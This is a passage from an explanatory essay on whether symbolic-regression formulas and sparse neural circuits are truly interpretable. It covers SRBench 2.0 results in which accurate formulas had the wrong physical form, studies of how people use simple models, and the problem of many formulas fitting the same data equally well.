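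The circuits can also misrepresent the full network. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post on LessWrong, reproduces the finding of smaller circuits, clearly in two tasks out of three. But the same pruning method also found a circuit of about 30 nodes that scored above 95 percent on a nonsense task, in which "is" must follow male names and "when" must follow female ones. In another test, where two people in a sentence had the same gender, the full network usually chose the right pronoun, while many of the extracted circuits almost never did. The post attributes these failures to the pruning rather than the sparse training.

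Another approach limits how many units can respond at once, without restricting the weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained 35 small models on children's stories. In their main model, only 8 of the 8,192 units in each of five layers respond to any given word. To measure readability, they had a language model describe what makes a unit respond, then use that description to pick out new passages that would do the same. It was right 87 percent of the time for the sparse model and 61 percent for a dense model with the same loss, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many units per layer as the dense model to reach that loss.

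Korznikov and colleagues needed a median of only 12 units to reproduce one of the model's predictions, so the rule behind a single prediction can be short. But the model has about 40,000 units, and different sentences use different ones, such as a unit for loud noises or one for the moral at the end of a story. A formula for all the predictions therefore has to include nearly all of the units.

### A network for the variables, a formula for the rest

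If raw inputs are the only obstacle for formulas, a network can turn them into a few useful variables and a formula can predict from those. Buckman's small network already works this way. Its three layers turn 256 inputs into 16 numbers, and its final step is an ordinary linear regression on them. That regression has 65 symbols and leaves 12 percent of the variation unexplained, compared with 58 percent for linear regression on the raw inputs.

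Only the last step, which computes the prediction from 16 numbers, is readable. It shows how much the prediction rises when, say, the seventh number rises, but the seventh number has no name. The layers that compute the 16 numbers contain about 99.8 percent of the network's constants.

The formula is more informative when the intermediate variables are meaningful in themselves. *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models* (2025) describes a hybrid of this kind for predicting cyclone intensity, a task at which ECMWF's network failed. A neural weather model forecasts maps of the atmosphere, and a program reduces each map to summary figures such as its minimum, maximum and range. A linear regression then predicts the storm's strength from these figures, the storm's current wind and pressure, and how far ahead the forecast is. A forecaster can see how much each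 quantity contributes, but not why the network predicted those maps, and any errors in the maps carry over into the regression's predictions.

The study also trains a small network on the same summary figures and a convolutional network on the full maps, which helps separate the causes of a network's lead. If the small network beats the regression, the relationship is curved, and a better formula might capture it. If only the convolutional network does, the summaries omit something in the maps that no formula in those variables can recover.

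## Is a formula that matches a network actually understandable?

A one-line formula can predict as well as a network without helping anyone understand what it describes. "Understandable" can mean three things. A formula is readable if it is short enough to take in, easy to simulate if a person can work out roughly what it will predict for a given case, and a correct explanation if it has the same form as the process that produced the data. The formula for the ball on the ramp, 5.00·t·t, is all three. It has five symbols, it is easy to see that doubling the time quadruples the distance, and constant acceleration does make distance grow with the square of time.

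Researchers use "interpretability" to refer to different measurements. *GENSR* (2026) counts the symbols in a formula, while *Dimension Reduction for Symbolic Regression* (2025) uses the percentage of known laws that a program recovers. A program can score well on one and badly on the other.

### Accurate formulas with the wrong form

In SRBench 2.0, Aldeia and colleagues also ran their 25 programs on 12 small datasets from physics and astronomy, with 6 to 236 rows each. Ten have an accepted equation. They rescaled every column to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. For each dataset, they then reported the formula closest to the accepted one in size and accuracy.

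| Dataset | Accepted law | Closest formula found | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leavitt (pulsating stars) | Brightness changes in a straight line with the logarithm of the period P | −0.94·log P | 0.97 |
| Hubble (galaxies) | Speed is proportional to distance D | 0.090 + D | 0.86 |
| Kepler (planets) | Period is proportional to a^1.5, where a is the distance from the Sun | 1.98·tanh(0.66·a − 0.56) + 0.78 | 1.00 |
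| Newton (gravity) | Force is proportional to m₁·m₂/r² | 0.34·m₁/(0.83·m₂ − 0.09/m₁) + 1.13 | 0.90 |

Only one program recovered a law, and it recovered only Leavitt's. This was probably an easy case. Aldeia and colleagues give the formula a size of 3, which is enough for a constant, a multiplication sign and one variable. The data table therefore seems to have included log P as a column, so the program only had to find a straight line.

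The formula for Kepler's data is accurate but has the wrong form. It uses tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off, so it limits how long any planet's year can be. Assuming the rescaling used the average and spread of all six planets, the formula gives Saturn a year of about 29 Earth years, which is nearly right, but it can't give any planet more than 37. Uranus's year lasts 84 Earth years. The correct law, written for the rescaled data, has nine symbols, one fewer than the tanh formula.

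Other formulas leave out variables that appear in the law. The gravity formula doesn't include the distance r, and the closest formula for gas pressure has an R² of 0.99 without including the temperature.

For seven of the 12 datasets, programs found formulas of at most 29 symbols whose R² rounds to 1.00, and none of the seven is an accepted law. Aldeia blames overfitting to noise and concludes that the programs produce small, accurate formulas that fail to capture the governing laws. Some of the test sets are also so small that high scores are easy to reach. The longest of the seven formulas describes measurements of supernovae:

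(sin(0.2·x·e^(−x)) − 0.04)·(0.72·sin(0.76 + 5.46·x) + x − 0.16) − sin(0.18 + x)

Anyone with a calculator can evaluate this formula, but it doesn't help explain exploding stars. None of its seven constants has an obvious physical meaning. As x grows, e^(−x) approaches zero and the first bracket approaches −0.04. The formula then becomes roughly −0.04·x − sin(x + 0.18), which oscillates forever, whereas a supernova fades.

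Scientists notice such differences even when the accuracy score doesn't show them. In *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* (2022), 23 people who had or were pursuing doctorates rated how close each formula was to the true equation. Their ratings agreed better with edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one expression tree into the other, than with R².

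### Nesting can matter more than length

Size is also an imperfect guide to how easily people can work with a formula. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, collected answers from 334 people, who each got eight multiple-choice questions about randomly generated formulas. Half the questions were about a formula's output, and half were about its behaviour, such as whether it stays bounded as one variable changes. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' average confidence and fitted a rule to the result, as a percentage:

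score = 79.1 − 0.2·size − 0.5·operations − 3.4·functions − 4.5·nestings

Here "functions" counts operations beyond ordinary arithmetic, such as sin, and "nestings" counts functions applied directly to other functions. Adding "+ x" to a formula lowers its score by 0.9 points. Wrapping a sine directly around another function lowers it by 8.6, about as much as adding ten such terms. The four-symbol formula sin(cos(√x)) therefore scores 58, lower than the 65 for sin x + cos x·√x, which has eight symbols.

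The weights are rough, because the rule accounts for only about half of the variation in the scores. The rule also measures only how well people can work with a formula, not whether the formula is correct. If tanh is given the same weight as sine, the wrong formula for Kepler's data scores 71, not far below the 77 for 5.00·t·t.

Even short formulas may need explaining. *Evolving Explanations* (Mayrhuber et al., 2026) describes a program that explains a formula at five levels of detail, from its overall trend to a term-by-term account. The program checks each explanation by extracting a formula from it and comparing that formula's outputs with the original's for 200 inputs.

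### A competition with an expert judge

In 2022, the team behind SRBench held a competition that used an expert's judgement of the formulas instead of a count of their symbols. The task was to predict COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths in New York state two weeks ahead. Each program ran ten times on each outcome, and the organisers kept the formula from those runs that was most accurate on the test data. Maimuna Majumder, an infectious disease researcher, then rated the statement "I trust this model" from 1 to 5 for each formula.

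The final score was the harmonic mean of accuracy, simplicity and trust, which a single low value pulls down sharply. The harmonic mean of 8, 8 and 2, for example, is 4, while their ordinary average is 6. *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2023) reports scores from 2.72 to 5.75. The highest is above the top of the trust scale, so the scores were probably calculated from the programs' ranks on each criterion rather than from the ratings themselves.

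uDSR won with an almost linear formula containing one interaction between variables. Operon and PS-Tree had been among the three most accurate programs in both the qualifying round and the tests on synthetic data, but they came fourth and seventh out of eight once simplicity and trust counted.

The published scores combine all three criteria, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from Majumder's judgement. She saw each formula's accuracy, its simplicity score and the name of the program before rating it, so her ratings weren't independent of the other two measures. She was also the only judge and rated formulas for only one problem. The organisers acknowledge that even an expert must first decide what makes a formula interpretable.

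### Do simple models help the people who use them?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. The simpler of its two versions was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other version had six more inputs, such as the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The two versions gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

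In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-input formula were much better at guessing what the model would predict. The test statistics imply a gain of about 0.9 standard deviations. Those who saw the eight-input formula guessed worse than the other groups, including people who saw no formula. The two-input formula has 9 symbols and the eight-input formula has 33. The formulas that RASR finds for benchmark tables average 27 symbols, and they can contain functions that are harder to follow than a weighted sum.

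People who could simulate the model did not follow its predictions more closely, although they would have done better on typical apartments by copying them. In the first experiment, they reported 0.25 points more confidence in the model, on a five-point scale, than people who saw only the eight-input model's predictions. This difference did not appear in the second experiment.

Seeing the formula also made people worse at catching its mistakes. For a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet, the two-input formula predicts too high a price, $1.52 million, because it adds $350,000 for each bathroom however many bedrooms there are. Participants who saw a formula corrected this error less than those who did not. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and between 0.3 and 0.4 in the second and fourth. It was absent in the third, where people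 wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. In the fourth, the difference disappeared when people were warned about the unusual layout, which suggests that studying the formula had distracted them from the apartment.

The participants were members of the public working on one task, so experts might behave differently. The readable model helped the researchers themselves, who saw its large weight on bathrooms and designed the misleading apartments to exploit it.

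A newer study also found little effect. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals with help from an additive model. Among those who had to choose whether to use the model, 63.9 percent used it after seeing plots of its curves, compared with 60.2 percent without the plots. Average errors were 109 bikes with the plots and 116 without, but this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers calculate that they would have needed 1,289 people to detect such a small effect reliably, so a modest benefit remains possible. Letting people adjust the predictions by up to 50 bikes had a much clearer effect, raising the share who used the model from 51 to 74 percent.

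### Is it only the labels?

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that simple models seem interpretable only because their variables have familiar names. His example is a diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make a pavement wet and slippery. With other labels, the same diagram could describe how the season, room temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep, and with random strings as labels it would make the same calculations. Wentworth concludes that interpreting a model means finding out what its parts correspond to in the world, which is as hard for an unlabelled diagram as for a neural network.

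One reviewer of the essay objects that five unlabelled parameters are easier to interpret than 5,000, although a trillion may be no easier than a quadrillion. Someone who saw c·x₁·x₂/x₃² with no labels could still tell that the result doubles when x₁ doubles and falls to a quarter when x₃ doubles.

The best reply to Wentworth is that scientists start with named, measured variables. The distance between two towns comes from a map, so we know what it represents before anyone fits a formula, whereas a researcher has to work out what a unit inside a network represents. Wentworth's argument still applies to formulas whose inputs are unnamed outputs of a network, such as the 16 numbers in Buckman's network. It also applies to some fitted constants, such as the C in the mobility formula, which nobody measures independently.

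Named variables also let a physicist check whether a formula's two sides have the same units, what happens when an input becomes very large, and whether the formula gives the right answer in a known case. One line of algebra shows that the gravity formula from SRBench 2.0 fails such a check. Its denominator is zero when m₁ is 1 and m₂ is 0.108, so the force becomes infinite when one body is a standard deviation heavier than average and the other is barely heavier than average. An equally absurd prediction would be harder to find in a network.

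*Auditable unit-aware thresholds in symbolic regression via logistic-gated operators* describes programs that build some constraints of this kind into the search. A formula that passes the checks can be useful well beyond its original data. *Introduction to using symbolic regression for interpretable machine learning in healthcare* gives the example of Newton's law of gravity, which lets physicists solve problems far outside its original scope, but also says that the value of symbolic regression over other methods in healthcare is still unproven.

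### When many formulas fit equally well

Often several formulas pass every check and predict equally well, as 105 did in the mobility study. Such a group, called a Rashomon set, weakens the claim that any one of its formulas explains the data. Suppose a search finds 20 formulas with the same description length, and assume that one of them is correct. Each then has a 5 percent probability of being correct, so if a researcher publishes one and interprets each of its terms, that interpretation has only 5 percent support.

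A feature that many of the formulas share is more probable than any single formula. If 17 of 20 equally probable formulas contain the product of two populations divided by a power of distance, that feature has a probability of 85 percent. So it is safer to report what the formulas have in common than to interpret the details of the best one.

Formulas that fit the training data equally well can also disagree outside its range. In another part of the 2022 competition, programs trained on inputs from −15 to 15 had to predict outcomes for inputs from 15 to 40. The true function was an S-shaped curve plus a small sine wave. Most of the programs' formulas predicted badly, often with a negative R², and QLattice's formulas captured the S-shape but left out the wave. The organisers point out that a program can't be expected to choose correctly among formulas that fit the training range equally well,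 and they suggest giving users several to compare.

*Complex Equation Learner* (2026) treats a small extrapolation error as a practical sign that a program has found the true formula. This is reasonable for synthetic data, where a short true formula is known to exist. With real data, researchers can look for a case where the candidate formulas give different predictions and measure it. Kepler's law and the tanh formula differ by about half a year for Saturn and by about 47 years for Uranus, so data from one more planet is enough to choose between them.
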